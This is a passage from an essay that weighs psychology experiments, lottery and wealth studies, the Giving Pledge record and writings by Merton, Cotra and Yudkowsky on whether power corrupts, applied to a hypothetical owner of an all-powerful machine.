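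An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options took one of the selfish options. The estimate was 61% for leaders with three followers, 59% for those with a fourth option, and 78% for those with both.

The second study followed 168 leaders through fifteen rounds. Beforehand, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the students what a responsible leader ought to choose. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and everyone heard the result of the poll before the game began. For the first five rounds every leader had one follower. Then 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after another five rounds they also got the very selfish option. The other 96 went on as before. The payments in points, at two dollars per hundred, were these:

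| Choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the payments alone | 100 | 70 |
| Share equally | 90 | 90 |
| Selfish, with one follower | 150 | 10 |
| Selfish, with three followers | 150 | 50 |
| Very selfish, with three followers | 250 | 10 |

Almost all the leaders had said in the poll that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Of the leaders who had said this, 47% of those who then got no extra power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% (13 of 67) of those who did get extra power. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39% among leaders with extra power, while it stayed at about 14% among the others.

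Because chance decided who got more power, this is strong evidence that more power made these students behave worse, but weaker evidence that it changed them. In the last five rounds, the worst option paid the leader an extra 150 points, compared with 50 for the earlier selfish option. Many people who would refuse to cheat for one dollar would do it for three, and that would have been true of them before the game. The middle rounds are puzzling for a different reason. The selfish option took 20 points from each of three followers, where it had taken 60 from a single follower. The total harm was the same, but some leaders may have found the smaller individual losses easier to excuse.

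So the result fits exposure at least as well as it fits a change in values. That offers little reassurance about the owner, who would have more options than anyone in history and billions of people to spread the harm over.

Bendahan and colleagues had also expected honest people to resist the effect of power. Several weeks before the game, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measures honesty. Those who scored as more honest made fewer selfish choices at the start. But extra power increased their selfish choices too, and Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that it affected them less than anyone else. The effect of power appeared in leaders with both high and low testosterone, but it was more than twice as steep in those with high levels.

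Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used the same game with 177 student leaders and added a test of whether people reason about a moral dilemma in terms of justice and the common good, or in terms of what benefits them and what others will approve of. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way, and leaders with more options made more selfish choices. The study found only suggestive evidence that the poorer reasoning led to selfishness. Still, the number of followers did seem to affect how these students reasoned, even after a few minutes in charge of three people, which fits Kant's view that power would spoil a ruler's reasoning.

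### Does a good character decide which way power pushes?

Katherine DeCelles of the University of Toronto and her colleagues got a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous are to a person's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of 102 undergraduates wrote about a time when they felt powerful, and the rest wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Every point improved the student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

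Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 173 working adults about cheating their employers. Being assertive was linked to less cheating among people with a strong moral identity and more cheating among people with a weak one. DeCelles and colleagues suggest that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and people with a weak one less alert.

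Other experiments had similar results. Serena Chen and colleagues reported in 2001 that when people who keep track of favours and expect a return had power, they gave themselves the lighter work and left the rest to someone else. People who mainly care about others' needs took on more of the work when they had power. The businessman is used to trading, so he may behave more like the first group.

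DeCelles found that good people with power behaved better than good people without it, which is hard to reconcile with Bendahan's finding that honest people with power got worse like everybody else. The studies used different questionnaires, and someone who scores well on honesty may not care much about being generous. But the more important difference is probably that DeCelles's students had no power during the experiment. They remembered having some, then took points from a pool they shared as equals. Bendahan's leaders could take money from particular people in the same room, who couldn't do anything about it. The holder's position is much more like that of Bendahan's leaders, so Bendahan's result deserves more weight. It also matches Doris's advice not to rely on one's own good character.

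Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports a German study that compared 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crime with 150 managers who were not in prison. The prisoners were more narcissistic. This fits the idea that power brings out existing traits, but the comparison can't show whether the narcissism came before the career.

There is also some evidence that only one part of power causes the harm. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links aggression and exploitation to the first. The machine offers both. An owner who used it only to live as he liked would have immense control but would exercise no more power over others than any other rich recluse. He might not be able to keep to that, since everyone would know what he could do to them.

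### What an hour in a laboratory can show

Giurge and colleagues object that most experiments on power ask people to remember having it or to act as a manager, and that both methods give participants a hint about what the experimenter wants to see. A student who has just written an essay about being in charge may move the fan because that seems like what a powerful person would do. This objection applies to Kipnis's and DeCelles's experiments, but mostly not to Bendahan's.

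The most famous experiment on power is badly flawed. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison and assigned 24 students by coin toss to play guards or prisoners. Some of the guards became abusive, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days. But in 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the experimenters had told the guards what sort of prison they wanted. We can learn little about power from guards who were following instructions to be harsh, though we may learn something about obedience.

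Some related work has failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported on 42 people who held either expansive or cramped poses for a couple of minutes. The two groups differed afterwards in their hormones and their willingness to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Those in the expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their gambling didn't change. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real. This is a good reason to be careful with small studies in which the experimenter tries to create a feeling of power within minutes. It doesn't count against an experiment with real followers and real money, because holding a pose doesn't give anyone actual power.

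The small stakes also make these results hard to apply to the machine's owner. Bendahan's leaders earned between $35 and $98 in the second study, which is a lot for a student experiment but tiny compared with the value of the machine. Larger stakes could make people greedier or make them take the decision more seriously, and nobody can run an experiment with stakes that large to find out.

Time matters most for the question of whether power changes people. Values probably don't change in fifteen rounds of a game, so experiments of this length can detect exposure and some lapses of judgement, but they will almost always miss a slow change in what a person wants. Researchers writing on the LSE blog described a somewhat longer study in real workplaces, in which they compared days when they had made people feel powerful with ordinary days. On the days they felt powerful, people reported being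 more abusive to their colleagues, but they also reported that their colleagues had been ruder to them, so they may partly have been noticing friction more. Even this study compares single days, while the technology's owner would hold power for decades.

### "The corrupt gain power"

The mock prison also had a problem with how it recruited volunteers. Zimbardo had advertised for students to take part in a study "of prison life". In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two advertisements, one with those words and one without. The people who answered the advertisement about prison life scored higher on aggression, narcissism and authoritarian attitudes, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other. Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners by coin toss, which made the two groups comparable but couldn't make either group typical of students. If a few words can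 affect who volunteers for two weeks of acting, the prospect of real power might have a much larger effect.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on risks from advanced AI, thinks that this kind of selection explains more than change does. Her *Does power corrupt?* is about people in the effective altruism movement who want power in order to do good. Her main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily to causes the movement supports and went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Cotra thinks that his billions changed him very little and that he was just as reckless before he had them. She takes him as evidence that "the corrupt gain power", because very powerful people tend to be those who wanted power badly enough to give up comfort, happiness and ordinary decency to get it.

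Whether a decent person should seek power depends on which explanation is right. If power corrupts, they should avoid it because it will change them. If bad people tend to win power, and power changes its holders little, a decent person should seek it, since the alternative is usually somebody worse.

Cotra doesn't claim to be sure, and she grants that power can lead people astray in other ways. People flatter the powerful to get what they want, a comfortable life is hard to give up, and someone may have to do harm on the way up that they can't repair afterwards. But she thinks many people who sought power to improve the world turned out fine, such as Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela. Her evidence is a handful of well-known people, and King and Mandela are weak examples of how absolute power affects people, because King never held office and Mandela served one term as president under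 a constitution.

Keltner holds nearly the reverse of Cotra's view. He thinks groups tend to give influence to people who are sociable and pay attention to others, but that these skills "deteriorate once we have power," as he told Scientific American. He and his colleagues found that in an American college sorority, the women who gained influence were those who looked out for the whole group, while the others gossiped about domineering members.

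Guinote's review gives some support to both explanations. Dominance helps people rise, and so do empathy and being a good listener. Seeming intelligent helps much more than being intelligent. Kindness may have helped people rise in a sorority because members can punish a bully with gossip, and it would probably help less in a contest for control of an army. One experiment in the review found both change and selection. High-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking ones did, whether they had risen by dominating the others or the experimenters had placed them at the top.

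### How far selection could go

Even if power changes nobody, selection can make abusers more common among the powerful than in the population. Suppose that 10% of people would abuse great power, and that they are five times as likely as others to win it. A town of a thousand people would have 100 would-be abusers and 900 others. If 5% of the would-be abusers and 1% of the others win power, the winners are five would-be abusers and nine others, so about 36% of the winners would abuse it.

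If *a* is the share of abusers in the population and they are *k* times as likely to win as everyone else, their share among the winners is *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*). With *a* at 10%, abusers make up 10% of the winners if everyone has the same chance, 18% if abusers are twice as likely to win, 25% if they are three times as likely, and 53% if they are ten times as likely. In the 25% case, an outsider who saw only the winners would easily conclude that power had corrupted a quarter of them.

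A reader of Cotra's essay used a similar calculation against her advice. Suppose a woman thinks there is only a 10% chance that she is the sort of person who would abuse power. If she is that sort, she is also more likely to win it, perhaps because she is a little more willing to lie. So on the figures above, if she wins, the chance that she would abuse power is 36%. The reader's own rough estimate was 30 to 50%.

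If her character had no effect on her chances of winning power, trying for it would be worthwhile unless the harm she might do was more than nine times as great as the good. If abusers are five times as likely to win, that limit falls to 1.8 times. She could easily think the harm would be greater than that, because a bad ruler with the machine could permanently end everybody's freedom, while a good one could end hunger.

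Cotra's possible answer is that somebody will win anyway. If our candidate doesn't compete, the person who wins instead also has a 36% chance of being an abuser, so staying out gains nothing. But this only makes her as good as the average winner. To have a positive reason to compete, she needs evidence that she is better than the other people who want power, not just better than her neighbours. A bad candidate would very likely believe he had such evidence too.

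All of this depends on the figure of five, which is invented. The best evidence on whether dishonest people are drawn to public positions comes from two studies that let students cheat with dice.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Higher numbers earned them more money. No single report proves a lie, but honest rolls average 3.5, so a student who reports almost all fives and sixes has probably cheated. Students with suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. The task also predicted behavior outside the laboratory, since government nurses who seemed to cheat at it were more often absent from work without a good reason.

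Sebastian Barfort and colleagues used a similar game with Danish students in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) and found the opposite. Students who wanted to work for the state were more honest. Those who cheated cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where they could expect to earn more. Barfort and colleagues concluded that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest people to the Danish state.

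The most likely explanation is that cheats seek jobs where they can make money by cheating. An official in India has more chances to take bribes than one in Denmark, which is among the least corrupt countries in the world. If so, corrupt people have no fixed tendency to seek public positions, and Cotra's pattern holds where a position offers a lot to an unscrupulous person. The students were thinking about ordinary careers, such as being a tax official, and few of them will ever govern anyone. But if this explanation is right, it is worrying for the machine, since no position has ever offered an unscrupulous person so much. An open contest for it would then be more likely to attract cheats, as in Bangalore, than honest people, as in Copenhagen.

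### Luck, science and politics

The businessman got the machine by chance, not by winning such a contest, so *k* is about one and he is as likely to be an abuser as anyone else who might have bought the same laboratory. Choosing an owner by chance is a real protection only if most people wouldn't abuse the machine, and the 10% was invented too. In the last ten rounds of Bendahan's game, four fifths of the leaders with extra power did at least once what they had said a responsible leader wouldn't do. Taking a few dollars from a stranger is far less serious than tyranny. But if close to 80% of people would misuse the machine, abusers would make up 95% of the winners of a contest with *k* at five, and 80% of the winners of a lottery.

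The scientist went through a selection process that chose people for curiosity, patience and skill in the laboratory. Nobody has measured whether those traits go with abusing power. But Guinote reports that power makes people more confident and less willing to take advice, which is a particular risk for someone used to being right when colleagues doubt her. A lapse of judgement seems a greater danger for her than a hidden wish to rule.

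Politics selects for wanting power more directly than business or science does, and a man who has fought his way to the top of a corrupt state has been selected for it many times. This explains how he got there but is little help in predicting what he would do next. Bendahan and colleagues checked whether students who were more selfish to begin with got worse faster when they gained power, and found no clear sign that they did. That may be partly because a leader who already took the selfish option in every round had hardly any room to get worse, a limit the head of state would not face with the machine.

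## Would a lucky businessman stay virtuous?

The businessman got the machine by luck, so the real people most like him are lottery winners. People who earn a fortune may have been greedier or more patient than their neighbours all along, but lottery winners are chosen at random, regardless of character. If people who win a lot later behave differently from people who bought the same tickets and won little, the money is probably the reason.

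### What lottery winners do

*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) matches Sweden's lottery records with its crime records, both of which are unusually good. In one lottery, scratch-card winners go on a morning television show and scratch a second ticket, worth from about $7,000 to $744,000. Everyone on the show has already won, so chance alone decides who gets a large sum. For another lottery, the paper compares each big winner with up to a hundred people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets and didn't win.

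The Swedish data covered 280,783 people. About 3.8% of players were convicted of a crime in the seven years after a draw. Each extra $100,000 in winnings raised that figure by an estimated 0.19 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In American tax records on about two million current and future winners, an extra $100,000 raised the share who went to prison by 0.04 percentage points from a base of 1.15%, an increase that chance could also easily produce.

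Cesarini and colleagues wanted to know whether a lack of money causes crime. American men in the poorest tenth by income are 60 times as likely to get a prison sentence within five years as men in the richest tenth, and the lottery results suggest that money itself explains little of this gap. The results are less conclusive on the businessman's question, which is whether wealth makes people worse. The margin of error in the Swedish estimate includes increases of up to about half a percentage point, so a $100,000 prize could increase convictions by an eighth without the researchers detecting it. When they left out prizes above about $595,000, the increase just reached statistical significance, though this was one of many checks and might be a fluke.

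Convictions are also a crude measure of virtue. They include drunk driving but not bullying one's staff or refusing to speak to one's brother.

Plato blamed the vices of the Persian princes on their palace upbringing. Cesarini and colleagues provide some evidence on whether family wealth has this effect, because they also followed the lottery winners' children. About 10.8% of the Swedish children had a conviction by age 25, and an extra $100,000 for their parents changed this by an estimated 0.06 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and growing up in a household that won the lottery is very different from growing up in a palace.

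Lottery winners mostly seem to go on living much as they did before. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) found that they cut their lifetime earnings by only about 11 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that, 5 to 22 years after a draw, players who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't, and the difference showed no sign of fading. At least with sums of this size, the Swedish winners don't seem to fit Socrates' view that desires multiply when a person feeds them, until nothing is enough. Only 20 of the Swedish prizes in the crime study were worth more than a million dollars.

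Lottery winners' opinions seem to change. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green surveyed 342 American winners and reported in 2006 that larger wins made people more hostile to the estate tax and slightly more hostile to government redistribution, but hardly changed their broader views about inequality. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald used annual British survey data on the same people to compare winners with their earlier selves. They reported in 2014 that winners tended to move towards the Conservative Party and become less egalitarian, and that the effect grew with the size of the win.

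Opposing the estate tax isn't a vice, and many non-winners oppose it too. But the winners had presumably learned nothing new about the tax except that their own families might have to pay it. Their judgement had shifted to suit their interests, and probably few of them noticed. The businessman would face the same bias with far larger interests at stake.

### Ten thousand dollars from a stranger

Lottery records don't show how winners treat other people, but *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Ryan Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that measured how people shared a windfall. A wealthy couple gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, including Kenya, Brazil and the United States. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. The half who were asked to post about their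 spending on Twitter were about as generous as the half who were asked to keep it private, though Dwyer and colleagues had expected the public group to be more generous.

This is encouraging, since Glaucon would have expected the private group to keep nearly everything, but the result is weaker than it looks. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment, said in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024) that "benefiting others" included taking friends out to dinner. The private group was also partly observed, because everyone reported their spending to the researchers every month for three months. According to Big Think, the recipients had to spend all the money within those three months. A cautious person would normally save most of $10,000, and someone who can't has more reason to treat a friend.

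The volunteers had answered an appeal from TED, which organises talks, so they may have been more public-spirited than most people. But they didn't know money was involved when they signed up, so none of them had come for the cash.

The gifts to charity are more informative, and another experiment found something similar. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people entered a lottery for 5, 100 or 1,000 euros and had to commit beforehand to giving away some share of the prize. The share fell as the prize grew. Nobody gave away all of the largest prize, although people often give everything when the sums are tiny. But people still promised roughly 20% of 1,000 euros, about a month's pay for someone their age. So ordinary people seem willing to give strangers a fair amount of a windfall.

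### Are rich people less ethical?

Most rich people didn't win their money, and psychologists have disagreed sharply about how they behave. In 2012 Paul Piff of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues including Dacher Keltner published seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In two of them, observers at road junctions near San Francisco found that drivers of expensive cars more often cut in front of other cars or pedestrians.

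Another of the seven studies is closer to the businessman's case, because the researchers randomly assigned people to feel rich or poor. They showed 129 students a picture of a ladder that stood for American society. Some students compared themselves with people on the bottom rung, which made them feel well off, and the others compared themselves with people at the top. Later the experimenter brought out a jar of sweets and said they were for children in a nearby laboratory, but that the student could take some. The students who felt well off took about 1.2 sweets on average, and the others took about 0.6.

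A difference of half a sweet is weak evidence for a theory of wealth, but all seven studies pointed the same way. The psychologist Gregory Francis found this suspicious, because studies of this size often miss an effect even when it is real. If each one had a 57% chance of detecting it, all seven would succeed only about 2% of the time, which is roughly the figure Francis calculated. He concluded that some unsuccessful studies or analyses had probably gone unreported. Piff and colleagues replied that such calculations are unreliable when they cover only a few studies and estimate each study's chances from its own result. That is a reasonable objection to the exact figure, but Minah Jung and colleagues later repeated the two driving studies with larger samples and reported in 2023 that they had found no good evidence that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse.

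The German psychologists Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle had already found nearly the reverse of Piff's result in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015). They used big surveys from several countries, some with more than 30,000 people. In most of their eight studies, people of higher class behaved better. They were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and were more willing to help. In a game played for money with a stranger, they were more trusting and more trustworthy. The strength of the link varied, but the researchers found no condition in which higher class went with worse behaviour. Egloff has said that journals rejected the paper twice, and that the hostility put him off ever studying the subject again.

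Much of this evidence comes from what people told interviewers, and well-off people may just be better at describing themselves as kind. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2021. They delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in the Netherlands, some expensive and some cheap, and recorded who sent them on. Rich households sent on considerably more.

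Together, the larger and more careful studies give little support to the idea that wealth generally makes people unethical. They are weaker evidence that wealth makes people good, because someone with a steady income and a university degree has had many advantages besides money, and may have more time to walk to the postbox.

Paul Smeets and colleagues ran an experiment that varied how much power very rich people had. They gave 100 euros to Europeans with more than a million euros in the bank and asked how much of it they wanted to share. According to *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, the millionaires knew whether the other person was also a millionaire or earned less than 12,500 euros a year, and the money really changed hands. The millionaires gave people on low incomes about 70 euros on average, but they gave less when the poorer person could reject the offer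 and leave both with nothing. They seem to have treated the decision as charity when they had all the power, and as a negotiation when the other person could refuse. The businessman might respond similarly, although 100 euros can't tempt a millionaire very much.

### Luck that starts to feel like merit

Dunn thinks it mattered that the $10,000 was a gift the recipients had neither earned nor expected. Other experiments support this. In 2002 Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren let people divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger. Fewer than one person in five kept all of the money when the experimenters had given it to them, compared with roughly three quarters when they had earned it by answering test questions.

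So the businessman's generosity may depend on whether he goes on thinking of the machine as luck. Bruno Deffains, Romain Espinosa and Christian Thöni tested how well people recognize their own luck in *Political self-serving bias and redistribution* (2016). They randomly gave each participant an easy or a hard version of a task, then divided the participants into successes and failures according to their results. Nobody knew which version they had. The version largely decided who succeeded, so success was mostly luck, even though it felt like the result of work.

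The participants then decided how much to redistribute between other people. Those who had succeeded were more likely than those who had failed to attribute their own result to effort rather than circumstances, and they chose less redistribution. They had nothing to gain or lose from the decision, so greed doesn't explain it very well. A few minutes of good luck seems to have changed their view of what other people deserved.

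A lottery winner can't easily mistake luck for skill, because everyone knows how a lottery works. The businessman could do so much more easily, because he did decide to bid for the failed laboratory when nobody else wanted it, and he did go down to the basement and work out what the machine was for. After ten years of telling the story at dinner, he may remember the purchase as shrewd. If he also comes to think that people without machines could have had one if they had shown more initiative, he may become mean to them while believing he is only being fair. He would have changed his values without ever deciding to do something wrong.

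Some rich people resist this way of thinking. Warren Buffett, the American investor who died on 1 December 2026, put much of his wealth down to the luck of his birth. He called this the "ovarian lottery" and promised to give away more than 99% of what he had (Hanson, 2026, *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*).

### What billionaires do with a promise to give

Buffett made that promise in a letter for the Giving Pledge, which he founded in 2010 with Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, in their lifetimes or in their wills. Nobody enforces the promise, and the organisers don't track who has given what, so the pledge is a useful test of whether very rich people keep their word when only conscience and reputation bind them.

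In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) used public sources to track signers' wealth and giving. Fifty-seven American individuals, couples and families signed in the first year. Thirty-two of them are still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown 283% by 2025, or 166% after inflation. Collins and colleagues calculated the share each had given away by dividing their giving by the sum of their giving and their remaining wealth. By that measure, only one living couple among the original signers, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion remaining.

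The measure is somewhat unfair to living signers, since the pledge allows them to wait until they die. Hanson reports that Buffett had given at least $66 billion and left about $157.5 billion, so he had reached only about 30% on the day he died. But his plan sends all his remaining shares to four family foundations by the end of 2034, which would more than fulfil the pledge. Signers who have died are a better test. Of the 22 American signers who had died, Collins and colleagues counted 8 who had given away at least half, though some estates were still unsettled. Only one, the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, had given away his whole $8 billion fortune while he was alive.

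*George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake 2026) reports that the pledge's spokesperson called the findings "misleading" because they left out gifts to foundations. But the main calculation seems to include such gifts, since it credits the Arnolds with money that went mostly to their own foundation.

Some of the shortfall comes from how fast fortunes grow. A fortune that grows by 283% in fifteen years is growing at about 9.4% a year, even after everything its owner spends and gives away, so an owner who means to give it away can easily fall behind. MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion, but Lake notes that her wealth keeps growing because of the Amazon shares she received when she divorced the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026, which was less than 0.3% of his stake (John, 2026). The same shares made both of them rich, so wealth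 alone can't explain why they give so differently.

The signers of the Giving Pledge were probably more generous than most billionaires to begin with, since only about one American billionaire in seven signed in 2010. New signups have fallen from 113 families in the first five years to 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that, according to New York Times figures cited by the American Bazaar. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to withdraw (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). If billionaires give partly because other billionaires admire it, they could give less when that admiration fades, and the businessman would have no other machine owners to impress.

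The control donors keep matters more to the thought experiment than the amount they give. Collins and colleagues estimate that 80% of the $206 billion given by the original signers went to private foundations, which donors or their families often control. Buffett changed his plan twice in his last two years, and in July 2026 he stopped giving to the Gates Foundation after two decades. His three children will not inherit the fortune, but they will inherit control of it, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*.

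There is nothing sinister in wanting a say in where one's money goes. But Buffett could promise to give away 99% of his wealth partly because, as he wrote in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), his family would "give up nothing we need or want". The businessman could likewise supply everyone on earth with houses and medicine and sincerely believe he had given everything away, but he would keep the power to decide who got what unless he gave away the machine.

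### When nobody can refuse

A lottery winner who wants his neighbour's house has to offer a price, which the neighbour can refuse. If he threatens the neighbour, the police will come, and if he spends all his money, he will be poor again. None of these limits would apply to the businessman, and some of the findings depend on them much more than others do.

The Swedish lottery winners lived under the same laws as before and had more to lose by breaking them. Their crime records show that money does little to weaken obedience to laws that are still enforced, but they don't show what people would do without such laws. The surveys of class and kindness have the same weakness, because the people in them had employers, neighbours and reputations, and many had grown up expecting to need all three.

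The modest changes in how winners live are more likely to apply to the businessman. Most winners worked nearly as much as before, though no law required them to. He would probably keep many of his habits too, and his friends might notice little difference in him for the first year or so. The recipients of the $10,000 were also about as generous in private as in public, so he might be kind even when no one was watching. But he would probably help people he already knew first, and almost everyone affected by the machine would be a stranger to him.

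The findings about judgement depend least on outside limits. The winners who turned against the estate tax had nothing to fear from keeping their old opinion, and the participants who mistook luck for effort had no money at stake when they chose less redistribution. Removing the police would not correct either mistake, and having nobody to argue with would probably make both worse.

Lottery winners also had no power over the people who lost. The student leaders in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues got their position by luck too, but they had power over their followers, and most of the leaders with the most power took money from them. Those students are a better guide than the Swedish winners to how the businessman would treat a neighbour who won't sell.

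## Would a disinterested scientist stay virtuous?

The scientist seems safer than the businessman, because someone who could have been rich and didn't care to be seems unlikely to start grabbing things now. Scientists have a reputation for this kind of disinterestedness, but the sociologist who did most to explain it didn't think it came from their characters.

### Where disinterestedness comes from

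In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed four norms that scientists are supposed to follow. They should judge claims by impersonal standards, share what they find, stay sceptical until the evidence is in, and work for knowledge rather than private advantage. Merton thought scientists behaved well mainly because other experts checked their results. Scientists police one another, he wrote, "to a degree perhaps unparalleled in any other field of activity." Some people had explained the rarity of fraud in science by saying that scientists were unusually honest, but Merton knew of no good evidence for that and thought scientists had all sorts of motives.

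Doctors and lawyers deal mostly with laypeople, who can't judge their work and are easier to exploit. Merton expected scientists to abuse their authority too wherever other experts could no longer control them.

Merton's remark that fraud was virtually absent from science now looks much too optimistic. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel made up data for dozens of papers before three young researchers reported him in 2011. But this case fits Merton's explanation quite well, because Stapel usually handled the data himself and nobody examined it closely for years.

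If Merton is right, the scientist's good record shows how she behaves among people who can catch her out. With the machine, she would no longer have to listen to them. She would probably stay disinterested to some degree, since Merton thought scientists absorb that norm and feel uneasy when they break it. She would also still discover mistakes in her chemistry, because a badly designed factory won't run. But she couldn't learn from an experiment that she had been wrong to move a town, and the people who could tell her might depend on her for food.

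Her habits may not carry over to such decisions anyway. Merton described how scientists behaved in 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country in the war. In the quarrel that followed, many researchers who had been careful about evidence for years stopped being careful on a question they cared about more, and accused colleagues in enemy countries of dishonesty and incompetence.

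The scientist has also already broken one of Merton's norms by keeping the design to herself. Merton thought that scientists disapprove of suppressing a discovery even when the discoverer has nothing to gain. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left important results unpublished. Aldous Huxley called him selfish and antisocial for it. The scientist has a better excuse than Cavendish, since anyone who could print a factory could print weapons. That may well be a good reason for secrecy, but someone who had begun to enjoy being in charge would give the same reason, and might believe it.

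### Yudkowsky's honest revolutionary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI, tried to explain in *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008) how people can take power with good intentions and then abuse it. His explanation is evolutionary, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take more wives and feed his own children better left more descendants.
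2. Nobody would help a man to power if he announced this plan, and people aren't good enough liars to hide such plans reliably.
3. A man who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt, and that the tribe needed a new one, would win support more easily.
4. Once in power, he would find it sweet. The extra wives and meat would feel like a fair reward, and staying in charge would feel like a duty to the tribe.
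5. Such men had more children, so people today have inherited both the sincere idealism and the later enjoyment of power.

On this account, the young revolutionary has no plan to abuse power, even unconsciously. He could search his conscience honestly and find nothing wrong. The account is close to exposure because the tendency was there from the start, but he had no bad wish to hide before he took power. To his friends, his values would seem to have changed.

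The third step doesn't describe the scientist, because she never campaigned against anybody, but the fourth could. She may be sincere when she says that power doesn't interest her, but she has never had any, so she can't tell how much she would like it.

Yudkowsky reports that he once felt the temptation. A journalist had written an unfair article about him, and while writing his own account, he realised that he could tell only his side, make the journalist look bad, and never have to answer for it. The thought gave him a huge surge of pleasure, which he compared to that of making a discovery or helping someone. He recognised what it was, sat still until it faded a few minutes later, and never sent the piece anywhere. He says he resisted without much trouble.

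This is one man's memory of a few minutes, and he had just been humiliated, so his pleasure may have come from revenge. Still, his comparison with discovery is a little worrying for the scientist, because she has often felt the pleasure of discovery in the laboratory, where it usually meant she had got something right.

Yudkowsky thought that someone who has beaten the temptation of power should still look for ways to avoid taking it, and he did not conclude that he could now be trusted with it himself. He admired George Washington more for refusing a crown than for governing well. He accepted that taking over might in theory be a person's only ethical choice, but he would need a lot of convincing. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people like to collect stories about temptations they have resisted, and that a chief who abuses his power may have dozens of them. Yudkowsky agreed that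 a few such stories are no reason to trust anyone as a tyrant.

### Objections to the evolutionary story

Yudkowsky expected critics to call this a just-so story, which is fair, because it fits some familiar facts but he offers no test of it. He also raised the serious objection that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been more equal than farming tribes, and often had no chief to overthrow. If nobody could collect wives and meat, a taste for doing so would not have spread the way he describes.

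A possible reply draws on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherer bands stay equal because their members join forces to mock, shun or even kill anyone who tries to dominate them. If he is right, some people did want to dominate, and the others stopped them. That would be a reason to worry about the machine's owner, whom nobody could stop. But this explanation differs from Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require any sincere revolutionaries.

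Several of Yudkowsky's readers also objected that he had made people sound too much alike. Carl Shulman pointed out that the people who gain power in Silicon Valley differ from those who win elections or rise in the Chinese state. Another reader cited evidence that generosity in money-sharing games is partly inherited. A third suggested that power is far more attractive to tyrants who fought for it than to kings who were born to it and often leave governing to their advisers. The scientist may be more like those kings. Yudkowsky answered that he had never called the temptation invincible. That is reasonable, but it means his account cannot predict whether a particular person will give in.

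Another reader objected that the account doesn't fit Stalin or Hitler. Both had nearly total power, and they seem to have used it much more to gain further power and hurt supposed enemies than to pursue the pleasures evolution should have made them want. This counts against the account, which predicts that powerful people will seek wives and meat but does little to explain purges. Someone else suggested Stalin's ideals may have been murderous before he had power, in which case power only let him act on them.

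The objection also makes the scientist's lack of interest in money less reassuring. She might go on living in the same small flat while she decided where everyone else was allowed to live. Her friends would see no sign of greed and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Why she should distrust her own conclusion

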